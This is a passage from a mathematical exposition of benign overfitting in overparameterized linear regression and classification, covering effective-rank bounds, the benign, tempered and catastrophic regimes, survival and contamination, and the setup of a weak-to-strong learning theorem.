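Write t for λ_i z_iᵀA_i⁻¹z_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, z_iᵀA_i⁻²z_i is at least (z_iᵀA_i⁻¹z_i)²/‖z_i‖². The cost of direction i is therefore at least

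(1/‖z_i‖²) · (t/(1 + t))²,

or about 1/n whenever t is not small. A lower bound on t requires only an upper bound on the eigenvalues of the tail matrix. They are at most c(γ + nλ_{k+1}) with high probability, whatever r_k is. For every k up to a constant fraction of n, this gives

cost of direction i ≥ (1/(cn)) · (1 + (γ + nλ_{k+1})/(nλ_i))⁻².

Now suppose that r_k < bn, so that γ < bnλ_{k+1}. For each of the first k + 1 directions, λ_i is at least λ_{k+1}, so the fraction (γ + nλ_{k+1})/(nλ_i) is less than b + 1. Each of these directions therefore adds at least a constant times σ²/n to the noise error, and together they add at least a constant times (k + 1)σ²/n. If r_k is still below bn when k is a fixed fraction of n, the noise error is at least a fixed multiple of σ². More data do not help, because the model in effect estimates a number of coefficients proportional to n from n noisy labels.

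If r_k reaches bn earlier, the same inequality gives a matching lower bound. Each direction i beyond k* contributes at least a constant times nλ_i²/γ² to the excess risk, and together these directions contribute at least a constant times n/R_{k*}.

Each bound holds with high probability, but there may be infinitely many directions, so the bounds need not all hold at once and can't simply be added. Bartlett and colleagues show that if each of a set of non-negative quantities exceeds its bound with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the bounds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

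The lower bound for the signal comes from a counting argument. When r₀ is large enough, the eigenvectors can be divided into at least about n log n blocks, each with a total variance of at least λ₁. Varying the true coefficients across these blocks gives too many possibilities to tell apart using n labels of limited precision.

### Effective ranks of some spectra

*Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings* (Bartlett, 2022) gives a simple benign case in which k eigenvalues equal 1 and the other d − k equal a small number ε. Here k* = k and r_k = R_k = d − k, so the noise term is k/n + n/(d − k). This term is small if k is much smaller than n and d is much larger than n. The total variance is k + ε(d − k), which is small compared with n if d is also much smaller than n/ε.

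The earlier example with 10,000 small directions and 100 training examples is of this kind. It has k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the noise term is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, close to the 0.018 found by direct calculation. When the same variance is spread over only 200 directions, r_k never exceeds 2n. If b is greater than 2, then no k qualifies, and the noise error is at least a constant multiple of σ².

The table gives the three quantities for six spectra with n = 1,000. The theorem does not give a numerical value for b, so the table uses b = 2 for illustration. Since the other constants are also unspecified, the last column gives only a rough size for the noise error, in units of σ².

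| Eigenvalues | r₀/n | k* | R_{k*} | k*/n + n/R_{k*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal to 1, then 100,000 equal to 0.0001 | 0.02 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| e^(−i), without end | 0.002 | infinite | none | noise error stays constant |
| e^(−i) + 0.0001, for i up to 100,000 | 0.03 | 5 | 99,000 | 0.015 |
| 1/i², without end | 0.002 | 1,999 | 6,000 | noise error stays constant |
| 1/√i, for i up to 10,000 | 0.20 | 126 | 7,200 | 0.26 |
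| 1/√i, for i up to 100,000 | 0.63 | 10 | 43,000 | 0.03 |

With eigenvalues e^(−i), the tail after the first k directions is a scaled copy of the whole spectrum, so r_k is 1.58 and R_k is 2.16 for every k. Although the tail contains infinitely many directions, its effective rank is never more than about two, which is too low to absorb the noise in 1,000 labels.

With eigenvalues 1/i², the effective ranks grow with k: r_k is about k and R_k is about 3k. But r_k reaches bn only when k is about bn, which is more than the number of examples. More generally, for eigenvalues 1/i^α with α greater than 1, r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k* is proportional to n and k*/n cannot go to zero.

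### A fast-decaying spectrum with a small variance in every direction

Adding 0.0001 to each of the first 100,000 eigenvalues greatly changes the exponential spectrum, as the third row of the table shows. This is equivalent to adding a little independent random noise to every feature. The added variance totals only 10, but it is spread evenly and makes up nearly all of the variance beyond the first few directions. The model can use this random variation in the features to fit the random errors in the labels.

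Bartlett and colleagues determine exactly how much variance to add. Let the original eigenvalues decay like e^(−i/τ) for a constant τ, and add ε to each of the first d, with all others equal to zero. The spectrum is benign if and only if three things hold:

- **d grows faster than n.** The number of effective directions cannot exceed d.
- **εd is small compared with n.** The added variance increases r₀ by an amount proportional to εd, and a large r₀ allows too much shrinkage.
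- **εd is not exponentially small in n.** The tail begins where the original eigenvalues have fallen to about εd/n, which happens at k* ≈ τ ln(n/(εd)). If εd were as small as e^(−n), k* would be proportional to n.

The last condition is very mild. In the table's example, reducing the total added variance from 10 to one millionth only raises k* from 5 to 21, so k*/n is still about 0.02. The tail's absolute size matters little for noise because R_k does not change when all tail eigenvalues are multiplied by the same number. A smaller tail just starts later, where the original eigenvalues are too small to dominate it.

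### Slow decay against a small total

The last two rows of the table show how the two requirements conflict. With eigenvalues 1/√i, going from 10,000 to 100,000 features reduces the noise term from 0.26 to 0.03 but raises r₀/n from 0.20 to 0.63. A slowly decaying tail spreads the noise over many directions with similar variances, but those variances add up, and their sum has to stay small compared with n.

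In infinite dimensions with a fixed covariance, almost no spectrum satisfies both requirements. Bartlett says in his lecture that the sum of the eigenvalues "must almost diverge". For eigenvalues i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α > 1, the tail decays too fast, as with 1/i². If α < 1, or if α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total variance, is infinite.

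Another of the paper's results explains why the range is so narrow. Direction k + 1 contains a share 1/r_k of the variance that remains after the first k directions. Removing the directions one at a time therefore leaves a fraction

(1 − 1/r₀)(1 − 1/r₁) ⋯ (1 − 1/r_{k−1})

of the total. If the total is finite, this fraction has to go to zero, and that requires the sum of all the 1/r_k to be infinite. For k*/n to go to zero when the r_k are increasing, however, r_k has to grow faster than k. Growth like k ln k satisfies both conditions. Growth like k(ln k)² or k^1.1 is already too fast, since the reciprocals then have a finite sum, and no infinite spectrum with finite total variance has such effective ranks.

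Even for the spectra that qualify, the noise term falls slowly as the number of examples n grows. With α = 1 and β > 1, r_k is about k ln k/(β − 1) and R_k is about k(ln k)²/(β − 1)². Then k* is proportional to n/ln n, and both k*/n and n/R_{k*} fall in proportion to 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the noise term.

The conflict is easier to resolve if the spectrum can change with the sample size. One option is to keep infinitely many directions but make the eigenvalues decay more slowly as n grows. For eigenvalues i^(−(1+a)) with a small a, r₀ is about 1/a and the noise term is proportional to a. Overfitting is therefore benign if a goes to zero more slowly than 1/n. With a = 1/√n, for example, both the noise term and r₀/n fall like 1/√n.

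The other option is to cut the spectrum off at a finite dimension d, which keeps the total variance finite however slowly the eigenvalues decay. With eigenvalues i^(−α) for i up to d and α between 0 and 1, overfitting is benign if d grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For eigenvalues 1/√i, the upper limit is n². If d = n^1.5, r₀/n falls like n^(−1/4) and the noise term falls like ln n/√n. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is unusual for infinite-dimensional data with a fixed covariance, and that the typical case is a space of very high but finite dimension with constant or slowly decaying eigenvalues.

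In the finite-dimensional case, "benign" describes a sequence of problems in which the number of features d grows with the number of examples n. If d is fixed, collecting more examples eventually makes n larger than d, and the model can no longer fit the noise exactly. The bounds for a given n still apply to a fixed data source while d is much larger than n, but their constants are unspecified, so they give the error's scaling but not its exact value.

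## How the signal, the data distribution, the norm and a penalty change the result

The 2020 theorem gives the noise error up to a constant factor, but its signal term can greatly overestimate the signal error because it depends only on the length of θ* and the spectrum, not on which directions contain the signal. In the worked example with 100 examples, one main direction and 10,000 small ones, the signal error is 0.008. The theorem's signal term is √(r₀/n) = √(11/100) ≈ 0.33 before multiplying by its unspecified constant.

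### Where the true coefficients lie

Tsigler and Bartlett bound the signal error separately for the first k directions and the tail. Up to a constant factor, the signal error is at most

Σ_{i>k} λ_i θ*_i² + (γ/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θ*_i²/λ_i,

where γ is again the sum of the tail eigenvalues.

The first sum is the variance of the signal in the tail, nearly all of which the model fails to recover. The second sum is the error caused by the implicit ridge penalty. Along a large direction i, the squared feature values add up to about nλ_i and the penalty is γ, so the model misses about a fraction γ/(nλ_i) of the coefficient. Squaring the missing part and multiplying by λ_i gives (γ/n)² θ*_i²/λ_i.

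In the worked example, this bound is (10/100)² = 0.01, close to the true value of 0.008. If a signal of the same variance lay in the 10,000 small directions instead, the model would keep about 1% of each coefficient and lose 98% of the signal's variance.

The new bound also shows that a very large first eigenvalue helps. If the first eigenvalue were 100 and the coefficient in that direction were still 1, the new bound would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the old one would rise from 0.33 to about 10.

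Under a symmetry condition on the features, Tsigler and Bartlett prove a matching lower bound for the average over random signs of the true coefficients. A better bound would therefore require knowing how those signs relate to the data.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

With a fixed spectrum and infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only if the eigenvalues decay unusually slowly. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* classifies overfitting by the limit of the test error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is the lowest possible error, tempered if it is higher but finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the limit is no better than random guessing.

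For eigenvalues i^(−α) with α greater than 1, the limit has a simple formula. As before, let τ solve n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + τ), and let L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ) be the fraction of coefficient i that the interpolator keeps. For features that behave like Gaussian ones, the test error, including the noise in the new label, is approximately

(σ² + Σ (1 − L_i)² λ_i θ*_i²) · n/(n − Σ L_i²).

As n grows, τ goes to zero and the model learns any fixed signal, so only σ² remains in the first factor. The second factor takes four steps:

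1. With λ_i = i^(−α), the equation for τ becomes n = Σ 1/(1 + τi^α). For small τ the sum is close to an integral, and substituting x = τ^(1/α) i gives n ≈ τ^(−1/α) I, where I = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α).
2. In the same way, Σ L_i² ≈ τ^(−1/α) J, where J = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α)².
3. Integrating I by parts gives I = α(I − J), so J = (1 − 1/α) I.
4. Hence Σ L_i² ≈ (1 − 1/α)n, and the second factor is n/(n/α) = α.

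The test error therefore tends to ασ² and the excess risk to (α − 1)σ². At α = 2, the excess risk equals the noise variance, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies a single noisy label. At α = 1.1 it is a tenth of the noise variance, and it approaches zero only as α approaches 1. Simulations with Gaussian features and up to 1,024 examples agree with the formula.

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* extends the classification to other spectra. If the spectrum is fixed and infinite, overfitting is benign when k/r_k goes to zero, tempered when it has a finite positive limit and catastrophic when it goes to infinity. For eigenvalues i^(−α), r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k/r_k tends to α − 1, the same number as in the excess risk.

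For eigenvalues e^(−i), r_k stays at 1.58, so overfitting is catastrophic. The test error formula gives a noise error of about (n − 1)σ², so more data make the model worse.

The Laplace and Gaussian kernels, both common, fall into different classes. The Laplace kernel measures similarity by e^(−distance/w), where w is a fixed width. For inputs with D dimensions, its eigenvalues decay with α = 1 + 1/D, so the excess risk tends to σ²/D. The Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance instead. Its eigenvalues decay faster than any power of i, and overfitting is catastrophic.

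These classes describe behavior in the limit, which may differ greatly from behavior at realistic sample sizes. For example, on a sphere of dimension 1,000, the Gaussian kernel's error had not begun to diverge at one million examples.

### Dependent and heavy-tailed features

The 2020 proof needs independent features only to show that all eigenvalues of the tail matrix X₂X₂ᵀ are of similar size. Tsigler and Bartlett assume this directly, though their lower bound on the noise error still requires independent features.

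A large effective rank does not guarantee that the eigenvalues of X₂X₂ᵀ are similar. The training inputs must also have tails of similar length, because each tail's squared length lies between the smallest and largest of these eigenvalues. For example, any suitable distribution can be modified so that each input has a 1/2 chance of being replaced with zero and is otherwise multiplied by √2. This leaves the covariance and the effective ranks unchanged, but nearly every training set then contains some all-zero inputs, and no linear model can fit a non-zero label on such an input.

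Features may also take extreme values much more often than Gaussian features do. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the tail matrix is still well behaved if slightly more than four moments of the features are finite, the tails have similar lengths, and a modified effective rank is large. In *Benign overfitting without concentration*, Shang (2021) derives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting from a "small-ball" assumption, which requires only that the inputs are not too often close to zero along any direction.

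Both results still require noise that is independent of the inputs, but a weak teacher's errors depend on them. Tsigler and Bartlett cite a counterexample by Ohad Shamir in which the noise depends on the inputs and their bounds fail, even though the tail matrix is well behaved.

### Other norms

The results so far concern the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but some optimizers tend to find interpolators that are small in other norms. The ℓp norm of θ is (Σ |θ_i|^p)^(1/p), so ℓ2 is the Euclidean norm, ℓ1 is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and ℓ∞ is the largest of those values.

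*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* handles many norms with a single argument, though only for Gaussian data. For the Euclidean norm, it combines two estimates:

- Every interpolator of length at most B has a test error of at most about B²γ/n.
- If the tail has large effective ranks, the shortest interpolator has a length of at most about ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/γ).

Setting B to this length gives a test error of at most about (σ + ‖θ*‖√(γ/n))². This bound approaches the lowest possible error, σ², if γ‖θ*‖²/n goes to zero. In the worked example the bound is 1.73, while the actual test error is 1.03, so the bound is loose when γ/n is as large as 0.1.

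The first estimate covers every interpolator up to a given length, so training doesn't have to find the shortest one exactly. If the shortest one is benign, an interpolator 5% longer has a test error at most about 10% above σ² in the limit.

For a norm other than the Euclidean norm, a quantity κ replaces √γ. It is the average, over random inputs, of the largest dot product between the input's tail and any tail coefficient vector of norm 1. For the Euclidean norm, κ is the average length of a tail, which is about √γ.

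Barzilai and Shamir extend the theory to non-Gaussian features for every p greater than 1. Suppose that k features contain the signal and t tail features each have variance v. If the features are independent and subgaussian and k is small compared with n, then overfitting is benign when, up to logarithmic factors,

v t^(2/q) k^max(2/p−1, 0) ≪ n ≪ t^min(2/q, 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here a ≪ b means that a/b goes to zero. For p = 2, the condition is vt ≪ n ≪ t, which matches the 2020 theorem. For the ℓ∞ norm, which Adam favours in some settings, it is vt² ≪ n ≪ t, so the tail features must have much less variance. As p approaches 1, the number of tail features must be very large. For p = 1.25, it must be much larger than n^2.5, which is about 32 million for 1,000 examples.

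The proof shows that the tail still acts as it does for the Euclidean norm. Let e be the part of the labels that the first k coefficients leave unexplained. The smallest norm of tail coefficients that fit e equals the maximum of eᵀa over all vectors a for which the dual norm of X₂ᵀa is at most 1. (The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm.) With Gaussian features, X₂ᵀa has the same distribution as a random tail multiplied by ‖a‖, so its dual norm is close to κ‖a‖ and the maximum is about ‖e‖/κ. When κ² is small compared with n, the model therefore chooses the first k coefficients almost as least squares would. With non-Gaussian features, each entry of X₂ᵀa is a weighted sum of n independent values, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian unless a few weights dominate.

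The argument fails for the ℓ1 norm because the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of X₂ᵀa, and the central limit theorem does not describe extremes well enough. Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which every tail feature is +s or −s with equal probability, for some s below 1. With enough features, every possible pattern of n signs appears. The smallest ℓ1 norm needed to fit e is then the largest absolute entry of e divided by s. The model therefore minimizes the largest absolute residual instead of the sum of squared residuals.

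Suppose there is one main feature x, equal to +1 or −1, and all true coefficients are zero. The main coefficient learned by ℓ1 interpolation is then the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the n products x_i y_i, so the other n − 2 labels have no effect on it. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1/5, at least σ² log(n)/9, which grows with n. With Gaussian features of the same covariance, the ℓ1 interpolator is benign, and its excess risk falls like σ²/log(d/n). The covariance spectrum alone therefore does not determine whether ℓ1 interpolation is benign.

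The construction needs more than 2n·2^n features for n examples, or over 10³² for 100 examples, so it provides little evidence about data sets of ordinary size. However, Barzilai and Shamir also fitted 75 noisy samples of cos(3z) with 2,000 weighted cosine features, and the ℓ1 fit was again clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits.

### Interpolation compared with ridge and early stopping

Benign overfitting is harmless only in the limit of infinite sample size. At any given sample size, a model that does not fit the noise exactly may still predict better. The interpolator is ridge regression with a penalty of zero, so ridge regression with the best penalty cannot do worse.

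The table compares the two in the worked example at three noise levels. The ridge results use the test error formula, with the equation for τ changed to n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + τ) + μ/τ for a penalty of μ. The last column gives approximate results for gradient descent stopped at the best time.

| Noise variance | Excess risk of interpolator | Best ridge penalty | Excess risk with best penalty | Excess risk with best early stopping |
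|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0102 | −3.9 | 0.0070 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 1.1 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

When the noise has variance 1, tuning the explicit penalty barely reduces the excess risk, because the implicit penalty of 10 is already close to the best total penalty. With ten times as much noise, tuning removes more than a third of the excess risk.

With little noise, the best penalty is negative. The tail shrinks the main coefficient to 0.91, and a penalty of −3.9 raises it to 0.94. The formula for the coefficients, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹y, still works because the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are all above 8. A negative penalty always increases the noise error, so it helps only if it reduces the signal error by more.

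Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the best penalty is negative when the noise is small, the tail contains little signal, and r_k jumps from below a multiple of n to far above it. In the example, r_k jumps from 11 to 10,000. When the noise is small enough, a negative penalty can reduce the excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor compared with any penalty of zero or more. In such cases, the interpolator is better than every model with a positive penalty.

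Early stopping uses the fact that gradient descent fits some parts of the labels faster than others. After time t (the step size times the number of steps), it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the part of the labels along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue s. In the example, one eigenvalue is about 110 and belongs mainly to the signal, while the other 99 are about 10. With noise of variance 1, the best stopping time is about 0.055, when the model has fitted 99.8% of the part with the large eigenvalue and 42% of the rest. A positive ridge penalty also reduces the noise, but it shrinks the main coefficient further. Early stopping cannot undo the shrinkage from the tail, so a negative penalty does better when there is little noise.

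A penalty helps much more when overfitting is tempered. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* shows that any fixed positive penalty brings the excess risk to zero as n grows, if the eigenvalues have a finite sum and the signal lies in directions with positive variance. With eigenvalues 1/i² and 1,000 examples, the interpolator's noise error is about σ², and a penalty of 1 reduces it to about 0.024σ².

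The same paper reports a regression experiment on early stopping, in which a small neural network learned a constant function from labels with noise of variance 1. At every sample size, the network came close to the lowest possible test error early in training. Its test error then rose as it fitted the noise, and settled above the minimum.

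## Why classification can succeed where regression fails

A regression that keeps only 1% of the true coefficient does little better than always predicting zero. But a two-class classifier uses only the sign of its score xᵀθ̂, and dividing a score by 100 does not change its sign. A true coefficient that has shrunk almost to zero can therefore still determine the predicted class, if the noise in the score is even smaller. The first theorem on weak-to-strong learning depends on this difference between regression and classification.

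### Survival and contamination

*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks on the same Gaussian data. Let z be the one feature that determines the label, divided by its standard deviation. In regression the label is z, and in classification it is the sign of z, coded as +1 or −1. The learner in both cases is the minimum-norm interpolator.

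If the features are independent and the true one comes first, the score of a new input has two parts:

xᵀθ̂ = S z + C g, with S = √λ₁ θ̂₁ and C = √(Σ_{i>1} λ_i θ̂_i²),

where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of z. The survival S is the amount of true signal left in the score. The contamination C is the standard deviation of everything else in it. The two tasks depend on these quantities in different ways:

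- excess risk in regression = (1 − S)² + C²
- accuracy in classification = 1/2 + arctan(S/C)/π

The second formula has a short geometric proof. The pair (z, g) is a random point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true class changes at the line z = 0 and the predicted class at the line Sz + Cg = 0. For positive S, the angle between these lines is arctan(C/S). The classifier is wrong when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges with this angle, so the probability of error is arctan(C/S)/π, which equals 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

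Ratios S/C of 1, 3 and 10 give accuracies of about 75%, 90% and 97%. For large ratios, the error rate is about C/(πS), so increasing the ratio tenfold cuts it to about a tenth.

For example, if S = 0.01 and C = 0.001, the excess risk is 0.98, close to the 1 from always predicting zero, but the accuracy is 97%. The regression fails only because its predictions are too small. Multiplying them by 100 would reduce the excess risk to 0.01 and leave the accuracy unchanged.

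### A spectrum with two levels

To find out when S/C is large, Muthukumar and colleagues use a covariance with only two different eigenvalues. Three exponents determine how it changes with the number of examples n:

- **p** sets the number of features, d = n^p, with p > 1.
- **r** sets the number of favoured features, n^r, with 0 ≤ r < 1. These have the larger variance, and the true feature is one of them.
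- **q** sets how weakly the spectrum favours them. Together they have a share n^(−q) of the total variance, with 0 < q < p − r.

The total variance is d, so each favoured feature has variance λ_F = n^(p−q−r) and each of the others has variance close to 1. As q + r approaches p, the difference between the two variances disappears.

The assumption that a single favoured feature determines the label also covers the case where a linear combination of favoured features does. All favoured directions have the same variance, so one can rotate the axes until the true direction becomes the first axis. The minimum-norm rule gives the same predictions in either set of axes.

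The tail after the favoured features contains about n^p directions of equal variance, so the noise term from the 2020 theorem is about n^(r−1) + n^(1−p), which goes to zero for all allowed exponents. But the effective rank r₀ is n^(q+r), so r₀/n goes to zero only if q + r < 1. Label noise therefore never makes regression fail in this model, and regression can fail only by shrinking the signal.

### Where the lost signal goes

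The many small directions fit what the shrunken true coefficient leaves unexplained, just as they fit label noise. An example with cosine features from Muthukumar and colleagues shows why this does so little damage on new inputs.

On n evenly spaced points around a circle, some cosines of different frequencies take exactly the same values. With five points, for instance, cos(x), cos(4x) and cos(6x) are indistinguishable. Suppose that the true function is cos(x), a favoured feature with weight λ, and that N other features with weight 1 match it on the training points. The interpolator gives cos(x) a coefficient a and each of the others a coefficient b. It minimizes a²/λ + Nb² subject to a + Nb = 1, which gives

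a = λ/(λ + N) and b = 1/(λ + N).

With λ = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the true feature keeps a coefficient of 0.091. The other 10,000 features supply the remaining 0.909 on the training points, where they all agree. On a new input they are uncorrelated and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √N b = 0.0091. This contamination is a tenth of the surviving coefficient, even though the model has lost 91% of the true coefficient.

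### The two thresholds

With Gaussian features, the implicit ridge penalty is about d, the total variance of the unfavoured features. From labels equal to z, the model therefore keeps a fraction

S ≈ nλ_F/(nλ_F + d) = 1/(1 + n^(q+r−1)).

If q + r < 1, S goes to 1, the contamination goes to zero, and regression succeeds. If q + r > 1, S goes to zero and the excess risk approaches 1, which is what always predicting zero would give.

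With binary labels and q + r < 1, S approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, because the labels contain only the sign of z. The contamination still goes to zero, so classification succeeds as well.

For q + r > 1, the favoured features raise eigenvalues of XXᵀ by at most about nλ_F, which is much less than d. The matrix is then close to dI, and the interpolator is approximately Xᵀy/d. Apart from scale, this is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. The sizes of S and C follow by counting powers of n:

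1. **The true feature.** Its value always has the same sign as the label, so the n products of z and the label add up to about 0.8n. This gives S ≈ 0.8nλ_F/d, which is of order n^(1−q−r).
2. **The other favoured features.** They are unrelated to the label, so for each of them the n products have random signs and add up to only about √n. There are n^r such features and their squares add, which gives a contamination of about n^((1+r)/2) λ_F/d. This is smaller than S by a factor of n^((1−r)/2).
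3. **The unfavoured features.** There are about n^p of them with variance 1. The same calculation gives a contamination of about n^((p+1)/2)/d = n^((1−p)/2).

Dividing S by the larger of the two contaminations gives

S/C ≈ n^(min(1−r, p+1−2(q+r))/2).

Since r is less than 1, the ratio grows with n exactly when p + 1 − 2(q + r) is positive. Muthukumar and colleagues prove the following limits.

| Range | Regression | Binary classification |
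|---|---|---|
| q + r < 1 | Excess risk goes to 0 | Accuracy goes to 100% |
| 1 < q + r < (p+1)/2 | Excess risk goes to 1 | Accuracy goes to 100% |
| q + r > (p+1)/2 | Excess risk goes to 1 | Accuracy goes to 50% |

More features make the middle range wider, because more unfavoured features spread the lost signal more thinly. The range ends at 1.25 for p = 1.5 and at 2 for p = 3.

Random mistakes in the labels do not change the thresholds. If each label is wrong with probability ν, independently of everything else, the survival is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the survival is halved, but S/C still grows at the same rate.

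### How fast the accuracy improves

The exponent for S/C agrees with the detailed proofs, up to logarithmic factors. The appendix of Muthukumar and colleagues' paper gives it as a lower bound on the ratio. In the appendix of Wu and Sahai's weak-to-strong paper, the bounds on survival and contamination give it as both an upper and a lower bound. The main text of that paper instead gives the exponent as p + 1 − 2(q + r), without the factor of 1/2 or the limit from 1 − r. This does not change the thresholds, but it overstates how fast the error falls.

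The difference is large at realistic sample sizes. For p = 1.5, r = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the ratio grows like n^0.15 rather than n^0.3, so halving the error rate takes about 100 times as many examples instead of about 10.

Muthukumar and colleagues ran simulations with p = 1.5, r = 0.5 and n = 529, which means 12,167 features, 23 of them favoured. The next table gives approximate values for that case and for a million examples, calculated with the earlier equation for τ. The thresholds are at q + r = 1 and q + r = 1.25.

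| q + r | Accuracy, n = 529 | Accuracy, n = 1,000,000 | Excess risk, n = 529 | Excess risk, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 92% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 82% | 94% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 | 60% | 53% | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, more data improves the classifier but makes the regression worse. This is possible because the spectrum changes with the number of examples, n. The number of features grows faster than n, and the shrinkage also increases. Even at a million examples, both values are far from their limits.

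Accuracy can approach 100% only if the true direction also lies entirely among the favoured ones. Wu and Sahai expect that this is rarely the case in practice, and that accuracy would then move between intermediate levels. For example, if 10% of the variance of the true score came from unfavoured directions, the model would lose almost all of that part. The learned and true boundaries would differ by at least 18 degrees, and accuracy could not exceed about 90%.

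### More than two classes

Wu and Sahai (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, extend the thresholds to a number of classes that grows like n^t. The correct class is the one whose favoured feature has the largest value. They prove that the error rate goes to 0 if

t < min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2 max(1, q + r)),

and to 1 if t is greater than this. Each class has fewer examples when there are more classes. Up to logarithmic factors, k classes reduce the survival by a factor of k, at least while k is below √n, but reduce the contamination only by √k. The ratio therefore falls by √k, or n^(t/2), and the condition says that it must still grow after this loss.

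The result also shows that interpolation can do worse than simply averaging the training examples of each class. Averaging does not fit the labels exactly, but it succeeds whenever t < min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)). If q + r < 1, averaging can handle more classes than the interpolator, because the interpolator's survival stops rising once it has recovered the signal. Favouring some features more strongly then no longer helps it against contamination from the unfavoured ones. If q + r > 1, the two methods are nearly the same and have the same threshold.

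### Other training losses and the role of the margin

Developers usually train classifiers with the logistic loss, not squared error. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin support vector machine, which is the shortest coefficient vector that gives every training score the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

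With enough features of similar variance, all these scores have a size of exactly 1, so the support vector machine is the minimum-norm interpolator of the binary labels. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if p > 2 and q + r > 3/2. In their simulations with p = 1.5 and r = 0.5, which their condition does not cover, it already happened at about q = 0.7. For p > 2, the proved range overlaps the one in which classification succeeds and regression fails, so the gap between the tasks does not depend on training the classifier with squared error.

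An older explanation for good classification is that the training examples have a large margin, meaning they lie far from the decision boundary. Muthukumar and colleagues tested this explanation with 32 examples and a growing number of features. The margin grew both in a model whose test error rose and in one whose test error fell. A standard margin-based upper bound on the error rate was above 1 in both cases, so it was uninformative.

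### The range used in weak-to-strong learning

In Wu and Sahai's weak-to-strong theorem, the student is trained on m = n^u labels, with u > 1, while its spectrum still depends on n. The same power count with m labels gives survival of order n^(u−q−r) and contamination from unfavoured features of order n^((u−p)/2). If the labels were correct, regression would therefore succeed when q + r < u, and classification when q + r < (p + u)/2.

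The theorem assumes q + r > u, and its successful students lie between these two thresholds. Even with real-valued, noiseless labels, a student in this range would have an excess risk close to that of always predicting zero, so its overfitting is not benign in the squared-error sense. Errors still spread over many small directions, as they do in benign overfitting, and this keeps the contamination below the survival even as the survival goes to zero.

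## A strong classifier trained on the labels of a near-random teacher

Wu and Sahai wanted a setting simple enough that they could prove when weak-to-strong learning works and when it fails. In theirs, a student that fits every label from a near-random teacher can still approach perfect accuracy.

They also required that the student be able to represent the teacher exactly, so it could copy the teacher's errors. This rules out an easy explanation. If the strong features could not express those errors, the errors would act like random noise in the student's training labels, and a linear classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise.

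### Training in two stages

The task has two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Two vectors describe each example, one of weak features and one of strong features.

1. The teacher sees n examples with correct labels and their weak features. It is the minimum-norm interpolator of those labels.
2. The teacher scores m = n^u new examples, where u is greater than 1. The sign of each score becomes the pseudo-label.
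3. The student sees the same m examples through the strong features and is the minimum-norm interpolator of the pseudo-labels.

Wu and Sahai say that keeping the teacher's real-valued scores instead of their signs would change only constant factors. They interpret the features as products of pretraining, so in the original experiments the weak features would come from GPT-2 and the strong ones from GPT-4.

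### How the weak and strong features are related

Both sets of features are Gaussian and have the two-level covariance described earlier, with exponents p, q and r for the student and p_T, q_T and r_T for the teacher. Here p sets the number of features, r sets how many are favoured, and q sets how weakly they are favoured. All six exponents apply to n, even though the student trains on m examples.

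Let Q = q + r and Q_T = q_T + r_T. A favoured feature has variance n^(p−Q) for the student and n^(p_T−Q_T) for the teacher. The other features have variance close to 1.

The teacher's features are a subset of the student's, scaled differently. The teacher's favoured features are all among the student's favoured ones, and its remaining features are all among the student's unfavoured ones. A single feature, favoured by both, determines the true label.

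For example, take p = 2, q = 1.2 and r = 0.2 for the student, p_T = 1.35, q_T = 1.1 and r_T = 0.2 for the teacher, and n = 1,024.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 11,585 | 1,048,576 |
| Favoured features | 4 | the same 4 |
| Variance of a favoured feature | 1.4 | 64 |
| Variance of other features | about 1 | about 1 |

The student can copy the teacher by rescaling the teacher's coefficients and setting the rest of its own to zero. A coefficient of 1 on one of the teacher's favoured features becomes √(1.4/64) ≈ 0.15 for the student, because the student's version of that feature takes larger values. Coefficients on the teacher's other features stay almost the same.

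In this model, the true feature stands out clearly in the student's data but barely in the teacher's. Zeinalpour and Najafi attribute the student's gain to this built-in advantage.

### The theorem

The theorem on weak-to-strong learning assumes the features and the procedure just described, along with three inequalities:

- **Q_T > 1 and Q > u.** Both models then lose nearly all of the true coefficient to shrinkage. Earlier results on classification already settle the other cases.
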